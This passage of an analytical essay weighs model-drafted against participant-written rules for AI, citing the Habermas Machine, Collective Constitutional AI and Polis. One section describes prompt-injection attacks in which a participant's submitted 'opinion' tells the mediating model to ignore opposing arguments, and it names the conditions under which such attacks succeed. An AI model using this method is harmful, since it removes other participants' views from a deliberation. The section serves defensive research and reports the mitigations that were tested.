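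Gudiño-Rosero also tried a version without a mediator, in which every agent wrote a candidate statement and the one with the best average rating won. This resembles a participant-written slate, though with simulated participants. The version without a mediator covered less than the one with a mediator for all three parties tested. Adding a mediator for each faction, similar to the layered process that Tessler and colleagues propose for large groups, helped the Greens and the Centre but not the other parties.

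When a statement satisfies every faction by blending their concerns into one voice, readers can't tell that the factions disagree. Gudiño-Rosero suggests that future versions state the points of disagreement explicitly. For a slate on AI rules, a separate statement for each faction would also show the disagreement and let people vote on it.

### Simulated voters who agree too easily

Filtering by predicted votes works only if the predicted voters disagree about as much as real ones do. Shao tested this with records of groups that had discussed the Wason selection task, a puzzle in which people decide which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. Shao gave each person's answer from before the discussion to an agent, so that the simulated groups started with the same answers as the human groups, and let the agents discuss the puzzle.

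Of the 45 human groups in which every participant had spoken, 51.1 per cent ended in full agreement. The matching agent groups did so 85.2 per cent of the time with a model in its ordinary chat mode, and 95.6 per cent with the same model in reasoning mode. When Shao replaced the familiar letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", the reasoning groups still agreed almost every time, but 74 per cent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

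If predicted voters behaved like this, the filter might rate a draft as acceptable to everyone when a real minority would reject it, and nothing would lead the system to prefer a draft that addressed the minority's concerns. Participants would then see a slate with less disagreement than there was in the group.

The Habermas Machine may be less exposed to this problem, because its reward model scores each person separately and does not simulate a discussion. Shao's results suggest that removing discussion matters for some models. When the chat-mode agents could not see each other's messages, full agreement fell from 87 to 31 per cent, near the human rate of 24 per cent by Shao's strictest count. In reasoning mode, full agreement still reached 91 per cent under the same condition. Unlike Shao's agents, the reward model also learned from real people's rankings.

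The puzzle has a correct answer, unlike most questions about how an AI should behave, and Shao notes that the agents agreed less than people did on a subjective task. The finding doesn't prove that every prediction overstates agreement, but it is a reason to compare predicted votes with real ones before relying on them.

Flechtner studied questions without a correct answer, using 1,320 simulated discussions among five agents each, on twelve topics from real citizens' assemblies. Before the discussion, the agents and the members of the real assemblies rated a set of arguments and ranked some policies. The average distance between two people's answers was 18.8, compared with about 6.5 between two agents' answers. Mixing models from different companies raised the average distance between agents only to about 9.5.

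Real participants moved closer together as they talked, while the agents moved slightly further apart. Unlike Shao's agents, these didn't rush to agree, but they had much less to disagree about than the participants did. This matters for drafting as well as filtering. A model that has to imagine the range of public opinion will probably write a narrower set of statements than the public would, so organisers should give it people's actual opinions to work from.

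Telling models to play different characters doesn't reliably fix their lack of variety. In a small pilot, Flechtner gave the agents value profiles based on real survey answers, and the distance between the agents rose to 27.7, well above the human figure. That much variety could fill a slate with positions more extreme than anyone holds.

### Participants who try to remove other people's views

When one model reads everyone's opinions, a participant can submit an instruction instead of an opinion, such as an order to disregard all arguments against the proposal. This is a prompt injection, text written to make a model abandon its task. Gudiño-Rosero tested such attacks using opinions from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the UK and found that standard models were widely vulnerable. The attacks worked best when a group was almost evenly divided, and when the injected text used calm, rational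 language that resembled an instruction.

An attack of this kind can remove a view from the group statement even though its holder wrote it down clearly. Gudiño-Rosero substantially reduced the problem by screening the opinions for attacks, converting them into a structured form, and training the model further, but warns that better detection may lead to more sophisticated attacks. On Polis, a participant can submit large numbers of statements or vote against other people's, but cannot change the wording of a statement someone else submitted.

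## Does the drafting model change the framing and what participants think?

A drafting model can influence a public process by wording the question or the options, or by changing people's opinions through the texts it gives them. Most of the evidence comes from discussions of public policy, not from processes that set rules for an AI. Some comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately slanted a writing assistant.

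### Questions written by a model

The wording of a poll question affects how people answer it. The pollster George Gallup wrote about this in 1941, and Tessler and colleagues mention it in their 2026 paper as a weakness of polls. The problem applies to their own experiments too, because Chinchilla, the model that drafted the group statements, also generated the questions. The researchers kept about 5,500 of them.

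Tessler and colleagues reviewed the questions for safety, ethics, clarity and potential to stimulate diverse discussion. Such a review can remove an offensive or confusing question, but it can't add a subject that the model never raised, and a slanted question can still pass. Organisers of a consultation on chatbots might ask "Should a chatbot refuse to share political opinions?" or "Should a chatbot answer honestly when a user asks for its political opinion?" Both questions are safe, clear and easy to disagree about, and they concern the same behaviour. But the first presents refusal as the proposal and the second presents honesty, and some people would say yes to both.

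Participants had some influence over the nine questions in the online citizens' assembly, because the researchers chose topics that people in the training sessions had rated as highly important. But those people rated questions from the model's list, so a topic missing from the list could not be chosen.

In Collective Constitutional AI, staff wrote the request "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" It suggested no rules, so participants could raise their own subjects, but it steered them towards short rules and away from explanations or worked examples.

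### Options worded by a model

A drafting model can add ideas that nobody proposed, as the Habermas Machine did when it suggested finding other ways to raise turnout instead of compulsory voting. Participants can vote against such an idea, but it is harder for them to notice one that the model left out.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes people who wrote with an assistant whose suggestions took a side. They accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already chosen which ideas they saw. The paper cautions that its evidence isn't strictly causal and that the persuasive effects may depend on the assistant having an opinion. Someone who ranks four group statements is in a similar position, because a model has already discarded the other drafts.

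A model can also shift a decision when nobody has told it to take a side. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had groups of three people help divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. In each round, a group discussed three of the charities for five minutes in an online chat, and then each member wrote down a split. The larger of the two experiments had 675 participants in 225 groups. Every group did one round without a facilitator, one with a model that summarised the discussion, and one with a model that stepped in when it detected problems such as agreement without reasons.

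Neither facilitator increased agreement significantly, but there was little room to, since the median agreement score after the first round was already 91 out of 100. Groups with the intervening facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than groups with no facilitator, and groups with the summarising one gave it 3.8 points less. An equal split would give each of the three charities 33 per cent, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of an equal share.

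In the transcripts, facilitators often restated the splits that participants had proposed, which may be how an unusual suggestion became the number that everyone else started from. Parisi and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory because they had not planned the sample size around it. They tested nine charities under two facilitators, which makes 18 comparisons, and some of those could look significant by chance. However, the reported p-values are below 0.001, so the results would remain significant after correcting for this. The experiment had no human facilitators, who might also repeat unusual proposals.

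A drafting model also has to decide which proposals to repeat, and those choices could frame a slate even if the model has no political bias. The charity experiment shows that a measure of overall agreement can miss the effect entirely. Participants can also write text meant to steer a model's draft, as Gudiño-Rosero's attacks showed.

Organisers who use a model to tidy up participants' own statements need to check whether it has changed their meaning. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) suggests looking at readers' impressions instead of the edits. It defines an opinion as distorted if an assistant's help makes readers see the writer or the opinion differently. Organisers could test for this by showing some people the original statement and others the reworded one, and asking both groups what the author wants. The test would work for human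 editors too. For example, "Never sexually harass" and "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users" might well give readers different impressions of what the author wanted.

### How far opinions moved

For each question, participants in the Habermas Machine experiments rated how strongly they agreed with a statement such as "Taxes are too high", once before the first discussion and once after the last. Tessler and colleagues calculated an agreement index for each group, which is the gap between the percentage of members on one side and the percentage on the other. A group of five that splits 5 to 0 scores 100, a 4 to 1 split scores 60, and a 3 to 2 split scores 20.

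The index rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main sets of groups, an average of about eight points. When one member of a group of five switches to the majority view, the index rises by 40 points, so the average increase is equivalent to one person switching in every five discussions. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent in one set, with similar increases in the other two.

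People reported that their views hadn't moved in 60.3 per cent of rounds, and that they had moved closer to the group's opinion in 30.1 per cent. But in two-thirds of rounds, they said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. So in at least a quarter of rounds, people reported no change and still preferred the model's text to their own. They may have liked the writing, or they may have taken on a new emphasis without noticing.

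Reading other people's opinions did not have the same effect. In a separate experiment, 372 people in 75 groups rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement index did not change (p = 0.64). The comparison isn't exact because they wrote no critiques, and criticising a text may lead people to reconsider their views.

The experiment with human mediators also had no critiques, and it produced some evidence that the model wasn't essential to convergence. In the rounds where the group preferred the mediator's statement to the machine's, opinions converged about as much as they did with the Habermas Machine. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the convergence may come from caucus mediation itself, regardless of who writes the statements. This analysis was exploratory and selected rounds in which the mediator had written something the group liked. People in those rounds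 had also read the machine's statement, which may have contributed to the convergence.

The convergence index also doesn't measure direction. It would rise by the same amount whether a mediator brought a group together for or against a policy. The online citizens' assembly is more informative about direction because all its groups discussed the same nine questions. If the model was pushing people one way, groups that never met should have moved the same way.

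On several questions they did. The table gives the percentage of participants on the named side before and after.

| Position | Before | After | Evidence for a shift in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60 | 75 | p < 0.001 |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39 | 51 | p < 0.001 |
| Encourage national pride | 42 | 57 | p < 0.05 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77 | 85 | p < 0.05 |
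| Reach net-zero emissions | 75 | 80 | p < 0.05 |
| Oppose free childcare from birth | 33 | 41 | Not significant (p = 0.156) |

Opinions on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and the three results with p-values just below 0.05 are weak evidence when there are nine questions. The shifts on prisons and asylum are much less likely to be due to chance.

Jürgen Habermas's theory that people tend to reach similar views after hearing each other's reasons offers a favourable explanation of the shifts. The shifts don't follow a simple political pattern. Support rose for more open asylum rules and a higher minimum wage, which are usually left-wing causes, but it also rose for national pride, and support for free childcare may have fallen. A general drift towards the majority can't easily explain the asylum result, because fewer than half of the participants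 supported easier entry at the start.

However, the assembly had no expert witnesses or fact-finding, so the model's statements were the main new material participants had apart from their own reflection. On all five questions where opinion measurably shifted, participants moved towards agreeing with the statement the researchers had presented. Survey researchers have long found that some people tend to agree with any statement put to them, and spending about 15 minutes on a proposal might strengthen that tendency. Giving half the groups the opposite statement, such as "we should not be trying to reduce the number of people in prison", would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the discussion.

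Deliberation is meant to change minds, so a change of opinion isn't a fault in itself. It is hard, though, to tell good influence from bad without deciding in advance which opinions are right. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx propose DeliberationBench, a benchmark that uses Deliberative Polls as the standard. In a Deliberative Poll, a representative sample of people read balanced briefing materials, discuss an issue in small groups, and answer the same questions before and after. The researchers had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six language models, found that the models' influence was substantial, and compared it with opinion change in four earlier Deliberative Polls. The Habermas Machine could be tested in the same way. If people in human-run Deliberative Polls on prisons and asylum also moved towards fewer prisoners and easier entry, there would be less reason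 to suspect the model.

### Could the model's bias explain the shifts?

Tessler and colleagues tested this with the embedding scale they had used to measure minority influence, which places each text between disagreement and agreement. For each group, they calculated the share of statements on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion, then checked whether groups with a higher share moved further towards agreeing. The estimated slope was 0.11 (p = 0.152), which is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, so they concluded that there was no evidence that the model's slant caused the shifts. In the main experiments, a similar test of whether statements that favoured the majority moved people towards it also found no significant effect (slope 0.058, p = 0.37).

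The article's one-page summary goes further, stating that the shifts were "not attributable to biases in the AI". A non-significant result doesn't justify that claim. A p-value of 0.152 means that if slant had no effect, chance alone would produce a slope at least this far from zero about 15 per cent of the time. It doesn't show that the effect is zero, or even small.

The slope was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.25. If both quantities are shares, as the description suggests, a slope of 0.11 means that a group whose statements all leaned towards agreeing would have 11 percentage points more people moving that way than a group with no such statements. The data are compatible with no effect and with an effect of 25 points. A study with this standard error would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the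 true slope was about 0.20 or more.

To argue that bias was not the cause, researchers would need an equivalence test, in which they choose the smallest effect that matters before looking at the data and then show that the confidence interval excludes it. If Tessler and colleagues had chosen 10 points, their result would have failed, because the interval extends well above 0.10.

By the same estimates, slant probably doesn't explain all of the 12-point rise in support for easier entry. If three-quarters of the statements on asylum had leaned towards agreeing, instead of half, the estimated slope would predict about three extra points of movement, and the top of the interval about six. Even at the top of the interval, the statements would have had to lean almost entirely one way to account for the full increase, although a smaller slant could account for part of it.

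That reasoning only covers slant that the scale can measure, and the scale is noisy. Noise in a predictor usually pulls the estimated slope towards zero. The test also relies on differences between groups, so it would not detect an emphasis that the model gave to every group's statements about prisons, even if that emphasis moved every group in the same direction.

A for-or-against score can miss framing altogether. Consider two invented statements about a chatbot:

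- "The AI should keep its political opinions to itself, because it could sway millions of people at once."
- "The AI should keep its political opinions to itself, because it may well be wrong about politics."

Both statements firmly support the same rule, so they should get similar scores. But people who accept the reason about influence have grounds to stop the AI from persuading users about religion or health as well, while those who accept the reason about error have grounds to let it speak once it becomes more reliable. A model that always supplied one of these reasons would shape how a group thinks about AI without leaning towards either side of the question.

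In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues write that the bias test "revealed no statistical relationship". They acknowledge that it is hard to make sure a model's errors don't subtly bias its output, and they encourage more work on measuring how perspectives appear in group statements. They tested a version of Chinchilla, so organisers who use a newer model would have to test it separately.

### Do people trust the machine because it seems objective?

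In May 2025, *Science* published "AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes", a letter by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg responding to the Habermas Machine study. According to MINT Lab's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they are concerned about how objective the system seemed to participants. They argue that people's trust may rest on a misunderstanding of the choices behind the system, such as the ranking method and how the model was tuned, and they call for research on how such perceptions affect the outcome.

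The researchers made choices that favour some outcomes over others. They trained the reward model on one set of people's rankings, and they picked the Schulze method over rules that give minorities a veto. Some participants may have assumed that an algorithm neutrally reports what the group thinks. If they had known about these choices, they might still have supported the result, but for different reasons.

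Tessler and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Their 2026 paper doesn't cite the letter, perhaps because they had presented the paper at a workshop in April 2025, a month before the letter came out. In the paper, they worry more about the opposite problem, algorithmic aversion, people's tendency to reject an algorithm's results even when they are better than a person's. They recommend explaining how the system works and letting participants see and correct the model's predictions of their preferences. These measures would also address part of Cohen and Kugelberg's concern, since people who understand the design are less likely to trust it for the wrong reasons.

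In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT used three exchanges with each respondent to argue against a common economic misconception and for the consensus among academic economists. As the title indicates, it persuaded people less when they saw it as politically biased. If the same is true of mediation, some of the opinion change in the Habermas Machine experiments may have depended on participants believing that the system was neutral. The effect could be smaller there, because participants read a compromise instead of arguing with a chatbot.

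Parisi and colleagues found that participants clearly preferred having a model as facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. One wrote that it "made sure everyone was heard". But the number of messages from each member was about as uneven as without one. The variance within a group was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summarising one and 2.14 with the intervening one. People also sent slightly fewer messages, about 14 per round instead of 15, and the summarising model wrote more than half of all the words in the chat.

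Being heard depends on more than how many messages people send, and a summary that repeats someone's point may help them more than an extra turn. Still, participants reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the facilitators shifted the money. Satisfaction surveys are therefore poor evidence that a model is neutral, including the Habermas Machine's surveys, in which participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view.

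### Writing with a slanted assistant

Researchers have tested the influence of models more directly by giving people a writing assistant that favours one opinion. In an early example, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views* (2023), participants used such an assistant to write about social media. It affected both what they wrote and the attitudes they reported in a survey afterwards.

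Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University followed this with two experiments, with 2,582 participants in all. They report them in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, later published in *Science Advances*. Participants wrote short essays on contested issues while an assistant, which the researchers had set to favour one side, suggested ways to complete their sentences. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the issues included standardised testing in education, the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, and some participants wrote without assistance for comparison.

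In a survey after the task, people who had used the assistant reported attitudes closer to its position. *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, puts the shift at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. That would be a large effect for a few minutes of writing, but the figure is second-hand. Scientific American reports that attitudes also shifted among people who used none of the suggested text. Most participants were unaware of the assistant's bias or of its influence on them.

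Williams-Ceci and colleagues also showed some people the same suggestions as static text, which had less influence than the live assistant. Someone who ranks finished group statements is mostly reading, which is closer to the static condition. Someone who types a proposal on a platform like Polis while a model offers to finish the sentence is in the live condition, but the proposal would still count as participant-written because the participant submitted it. Drafting help inside a participant-written process could therefore influence opinions more than a model that openly drafts the whole statement.

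The researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced its influence. Warnings have worked better in a different kind of task. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which people classified items with the help of an AI that made systematic errors. Precise information about the AI's error rate helped in one experiment, and a general warning helped in another. In the third, a general warning didn't stop people from following wrong suggestions while they had the AI's help, but it made them less likely to repeat the AI's errors when they later worked alone.

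The tasks may explain the difference. A classification has a correct answer, so a person who has been warned can check each suggestion against the item. An opinion about the death penalty can't be checked this way, and a suggestion that fits what someone half believes will seem to be their own thought. Opinions about how a chatbot should behave are more like those about the death penalty, so organisers shouldn't expect a disclaimer to be enough.

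In these experiments, researchers chose a consistent slant for the assistant, so the results show what a slanted model can do but don't measure how slanted an ordinary drafting model is. The charity experiment shows that a model can shift a group's decision even without being instructed to take a slant, but the shift seems to have come from what the model repeated, and there is no evidence that it had a slant of its own.

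### Human organisers frame things too

Human organisers influence a public process in many of the same ways. The organisers of Collective Constitutional AI chose the question, wrote 21 seed statements, removed or reworded submissions and merged the winning statements. The process had one set of seeds and one moderation team, so it can't show how different the result would have been with other seeds or moderators. It also didn't measure participants' opinions before and after they voted, so nobody knows whether reading the seeds changed anyone's mind.

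The direct comparison between people and a model is between human mediators and the Habermas Machine. Outside raters in that study thought the human mediators' statements were more likely than the machine's to express the writer's own opinion. This is evidence that human drafters can be more visibly biased than a model, but it doesn't rule out a slant in the machine's statements that raters couldn't see.

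Drafters' biases can also mostly cancel out when each group has a different drafter. Suppose 40 groups each have their own human mediator, and each mediator's leanings shift the group's opinion by about 10 points in a random direction. The average over all the groups will typically be off by about 1.6 points, which is 10 divided by the square root of 40. If one model with a consistent slant of 10 points drafts for all 40 groups, the average will be off by the full 10. A single team of human moderators has the same problem, because its habits affect every statement.

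Participants who write their own statements are more like the 40 mediators. Each has a slant, often a strong one, but the slants differ, and people who dislike one wording can vote for another or propose their own. Organisers also have limited influence, since most of the final principles in Collective Constitutional AI did not come from their seed statements. When a model drafts every statement, its tendencies affect all of them.

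Human framing is often easier to trace. Anyone who reads the published mergers from Collective Constitutional AI can see that "political" disappeared from the rule on balance and ask the staff why. But with a drafting model, organisers can keep every draft and run the model again on the same opinions, which nobody can do with a human editor. They could also reorder the opinions or remove one person's and see what changes. Tessler and colleagues published their questions and data, so outsiders can run some of these checks.

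## If participants approve the final text, does it matter who wrote it?

Even if tests found no slant in a drafting model and participants liked what it wrote, some people would argue that a rule isn't the public's unless the public wrote it. Others would reply that people make a rule their own when they read it, have a chance to object and then approve it.

### Adopting other people's words

People often adopt words that someone else wrote. Voters decide on ballot measures that officials or campaigners drafted, and few of the ministers who sign a treaty wrote any of its clauses. A politician who delivers a speech by a speechwriter is still responsible for every line. Tessler and colleagues list contracts, jury deliberations, diplomatic negotiations and constitutional conventions among the occasions when a group must agree on a written text. Often, one person or a small committee writes a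 draft and everyone else decides whether they can accept it.

On this view, a text belongs to the people who endorse it, as long as they know what it says and are free to object to or refuse it.

The Habermas Machine experiments offer the best evidence that people can recognise their views in a model's text. At the end of each round, participants reported which text best expressed their current view. They chose the final group statement in 66.6 per cent of rounds and their own original opinion in 33.3 per cent.

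The comparison gave the group statement an advantage. Participants had written their opinions in five minutes, before they knew what anyone else thought, and could not revise them. By the end of the round, the group statement had been through a vote, critiques and a revision. The two percentages also add up to almost 100, which leaves little or no room for people who thought that neither text, or both equally, expressed their view. A fairer test would let people revise their own paragraph before the comparison.

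Tessler and colleagues write that people may endorse a statement because they think it came out of a fair process, even if they don't agree with all of it. In their 2026 paper, they describe common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, which need not be a deep personal belief. They present the model's texts as proposals for people to criticise, refine, and approve or reject.

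Saying that participants approved a text is a weaker claim than saying they wrote it, but approval may be enough for a rule about a chatbot. People live under many rules they would have worded differently.

### What people lose when they don't find the words

In contract law, who wrote a text can matter even after both parties have signed it. When a term is ambiguous, courts in many countries interpret it against the party that drafted it, because the drafter could have chosen clearer words and may have known what the unclear ones would allow.

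A deeper objection is that people often discover what they think by trying to say it. Monti (2026) argues in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* that chatbots gradually change the words people have for assessing their own needs and wants. Monti draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor, who held that putting a feeling into words helps shape it. If a few systems supply the vocabulary in which a whole community discusses its values, Monti sees a risk that whoever controls those systems will dominate the community.

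A participant may feel uneasy because a chatbot praises everything she writes. If she has to describe the problem herself, she may decide that the chatbot is lying to her, or that it is trying to keep her online. The first complaint calls for a rule about honesty and the second for a rule about how the company makes money. If a model instead offers her the statement "The AI should be supportive but honest", she will probably approve it, and she may never work out which complaint was hers.

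Monti's argument is philosophical and concerns talking to chatbots, not voting on a draft. The Habermas Machine has everyone write before they see any of the model's text, so participants find their own words first. But the 66.6 per cent fits Monti's account as well as it fits the case for approval, because people who preferred the group statement may have found a better expression of their view or may have exchanged their own vocabulary for the model's.

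Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects to how little people do in the system. Participants act on only four occasions, twice to write and twice to evaluate texts. (Choosing between the two winning statements at the end is a fifth occasion, also an evaluation.) They do this in private, so nobody has to defend an opinion to another member or answer a reply. Palomo Hernández concludes that the participant is a "political patient" rather than a "political agent". On this account, people should use deliberation to work out what their preferences ought to be, but the machine collects the preferences they already have and looks for the text that will win the most support.

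Some participants changed their views. Palomo Hernández argues that the change came from a text built on predictions of what people would accept, rather than from an argument between equals. The experiments can't show whether this is right, because none included a group whose members talked to each other. Palomo Hernández also relied on DeepMind's published descriptions and did not study the system in use.

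Jürgen Habermas's theory partly supports both sides. His principle, as Monti quotes it, is that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could approve it "in their capacity as participants in a practical discourse". So approval is essential, but it has to come from people taking part in an argument.

Much the same criticism applies to Polis. In *Computing consensus*, a study of the platform, the linguistic anthropologist Connor (2026) points out that people can vote on a statement but can't reply to it. Colin Megill, a Polis co-founder, defended this at a conference in 2022. He said that most people on social media read and don't write, because writing takes much more effort than clicking, and that voting lets everybody take part. But people who only vote on Polis write nothing, while every participant in the Habermas Machine writes an opinion and a critique. If it matters that people put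 their views into their own words, some participant-written processes require less of the average participant than a model-drafted one does.

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra adds that deliberation should build trust, empathy and respect. The Habermas Machine study didn't measure whether participants came to respect the people they disagreed with. Without measuring this, he argues, nobody can tell real agreement from wording that leaves the tensions in place. He also shares Cohen and Kugelberg's worry about people trusting a machine that seems neutral.

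In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation loses some of the trust and empathy of a face-to-face meeting, but say people may be franker when nobody is watching. They leave open whether personal bonds are necessary for a good proposal or for its lasting acceptance. They also report that participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints, which answers part of Sætra's objection but is not evidence about respect or trust. The loss is probably more serious for neighbours who have to carry out a decision together than for strangers setting rules for a company's chatbot.

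### Approving a text that leaves out what people cared about

A fluent text can win approval because it omits everything that anyone might dispute. Connor examines an example from Bowling Green, Kentucky, where residents used Polis in 2018 to say what would make the area a better place to live. In a 2023 experiment, the platform's developers gave the residents' comments to Claude and had it write new statements likely to win consensus. They hoped such statements would make participants "feel understood".

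Connor compares Claude's six statements with the ten statements by residents that had the highest ratio of agreement to disagreement. The table pairs four of those ten with Claude's closest statements.

| Residents' statement (shortened) | Agree | Disagree | Closest statement by Claude (shortened) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials with connections to a project should not vote on it | 509 | 23 | None |
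| Too many developers who profit are "calling the shots" | 143 | 4 | We should advocate for better urban planning |
| Cable companies should have more competitive rates | 550 | 20 | Changes in technology should "benefit and connect our community" |
| Traffic needs to flow better, especially on Scottsville Road | 612 | 29 | We should advocate for better transport options |

Half of the residents' top ten statements were about cable or internet service, but Claude mentioned neither prices nor competition. Residents mostly wrote about what local government or particular companies should do, while Claude wrote about what "we" should do, which turned complaints about people in power into advice to the public.

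Much of this loss came from how the developers set up the task. They had Claude summarise the comments and then work from its own summary. The summary listed subjects that people agreed about, including traffic and media, but not what they had agreed on. A model that works from the full opinions, as the Habermas Machine does, has more information to use. The developers also used a 2023 version of Claude, and Connor doesn't claim that the six statements are typical of what Claude writes.

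The residents never voted on Claude's statements. A vote would probably have shown broad approval, because few people would vote against better urban planning, but it would not have shown that the complaint about officials' conflicts of interest was missing. Approval can show that people accept what a text contains, but it is a poor way to find out what the text left out.

People notice some omissions. In DeepMind's 2022 study, members whose opinions the model never received noticed the omission, but they rated the statement's quality about as highly as the other members did. Good writing can therefore hide an omission from anyone who judges a text by how well it reads.

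The same thing could happen with rules for an AI. For example, 50 people might write that a chatbot company should not sell what users tell it. If a model rewrote this as "We should all handle personal information responsibly" and the 50 approved it, the company's duty would disappear, although nobody had voted against it.

### Does a chance to object make people authors?

The Habermas Machine addresses these objections mainly through its critique round. Groups preferred revisions that drew on their critiques to revisions that didn't, with an estimated effect of 0.34 after allowing for length. If this is on the log-odds scale that Tessler and colleagues used elsewhere, members would choose the statement written with critiques about 58 per cent of the time. According to the 2026 paper, most participants also said in surveys that they had affected the outcome.

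These results show that participants had influence, which is part of authorship. But they influence the text without writing it, since they can only ask for changes. They see the revised statements but not each other's critiques, so it's hard for them to know whether their own objection led to a change, or why the model ignored their objection.

A critique also depends on somebody noticing the problem, so it works well against a sentence a member dislikes but less well against a missing idea, especially one the member had not yet put into words.

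Participants can't refuse the result either. They may rate a statement "strongly disagree", but the counting rule still picks a winner, and the last step is a choice between two of the model's texts. Palomo Hernández objects that a group can't conclude that its members' positions are irreconcilable. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a disagreement, for example by saying that the group accepts one point and is divided on another. The reply is reasonable, but whether such a statement gets written depends on the model. The argument from ballot measures depends on voters being able to reject a proposal and keep things as they are.

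Organisers could easily fix much of this by adding "none of these" to the ballot, requiring a minimum level of agreement before adopting a text, and showing each participant how the revision dealt with their critique. It would then be fair to say that the group approved the text freely, even though, like people who sign a treaty, they hadn't written it.

### Were the authors of the public constitution still its authors?

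In the Habermas Machine, people approve a final text that they didn't write. Collective Constitutional AI has the opposite problem, because its participants wrote most of the statements but never voted on the final text.

Whether a participant remained an author depends on what the editing did. A useful test is whether they could still cite the final principle against the behaviour they objected to. The person who submitted "Never sexually harass" could, because the final wording is still an instruction to the judging model to avoid responses that users would see as harassment. The person who wrote that AI "should only be used as a tool for good" could not, because the merged principle, that the AI should be "oriented towards the good", contains no rule that a user would break by using the chatbot for fraud. The first participant remained an author whose words were edited, while the second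 was closer to a source of ideas.

Few participants were authors even in the first sense. Fewer than half of the 275 statements passed, and participants wrote fewer than 130 of those. Even if a different person had written each one, more than 85 per cent of the 1,002 participants would have written none of the statements that passed. They voted on parts of a public constitution that other people wrote.

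Not every participant writes the rules, so the case for participant-written statements has to be that any participant could have written them, and that those who did belong to the same public. That still has some value because, unlike a language model, a participant who words a rule will live with the chatbot it shapes and knows what complaint lay behind it.

A set of winning statements may also have no author as a whole, even if each statement has one. Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association near Amsterdam, told Connor that his group had tried Polis once and dropped it, partly because of concerns about data protection. Polis had labeled the result a consensus, but he saw no substantive connection between the winning statements and didn't think "consensus" was the right word. He believed a group could reach consensus only by discussing a question in person. The public constitution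 has the same weakness, because participants voted on statements one at a time and nobody asked them how the statements fitted together or which should prevail in a conflict.

### Choosing a constitution without drafting one

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (June 2026) proposes a system that would completely separate approval from authorship. A People's AI Constitution Council of 100 Americans, chosen at random to represent the country, would serve for two years. After a three-month briefing on AI, the council would choose three constitutions. Developers that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three, but other developers could ignore them.

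Frazier specifies that the council would be "selecting—not drafting". AI companies and a few non-profit and university research organisations could submit constitutions, as could members of the public who gathered at least 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models, would check submissions for gaps and undue risks but would not choose among them. Later councils could keep, amend or replace the three constitutions.

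Having the council choose a constitution suits documents as long as the current ones. A hundred people who had never met would find it hard to write something like Anthropic's 2026 document, but they could read and compare several. They would also be far better informed than someone who ranks four statements in a 15-minute session. Under Frazier's plan, the Center would test how models trained on each constitution perform. If the council saw these results before choosing, members could judge how each chatbot behaves, which is hard to predict from the text alone.

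However, the council could only choose among other people's ideas. An AI company can write a constitution whenever it likes, but a citizen needs 100,000 supporters to submit one, while a participant on Polis needs none to submit a statement. If no submission restricted what companies do with users' conversations, a council that unanimously wanted such a rule could not add it in its first term. Members would also learn much of what they know about AI from experts in government and industry, who might see the existing constitutions as the natural range of choices.

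If the council chooses three constitutions instead of one, it doesn't have to find a single text that suits everyone, so the three could express different values. But each company would then make the final choice among the three, and could take the one that changed its product least.

The power to amend gives participants back some of the drafting. When AI capabilities outgrow a constitution, the Center could reconvene the council and suggest sample amendments. But whoever writes the samples would have much of the influence that a drafting model has, because council members would start from a finished text.

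Frazier wants the public to help shape these documents, which a small number of private companies now write. The council would give 100 citizens real power to refuse the final text, which participants in the Habermas Machine and Collective Constitutional AI did not have. But the council's members could not propose a rule missing from the submissions, and people outside the council would neither write nor approve the result. Frazier calls the plan a brief sketch and expects flaws in the details. Letting the first council amend the submissions, as later councils could, would remove one flaw.

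## How can participants and models share the drafting?

Several organisations have divided the drafting of rules for AI systems between members of the public and a language model. In most of these projects, staff also shaped the text by deciding which drafts to keep.

### OpenAI's public input on the Model Spec

In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that each person saw between 5 and 20 invented user prompts on subjects where people disagree about the ideal answer. For every prompt, participants ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking. They also rated some ready-made criteria for a good answer and could write their own. They did not comment on the Model Spec itself.

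Models wrote the four answers that participants compared. OpenAI generated three to reflect different opinions about how to respond, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Many people find it easier to choose between answers than to write a rule, so this method probably collects opinions from people who would leave a text box blank. But a participant who wanted a fifth kind of answer could only describe it in the comments.

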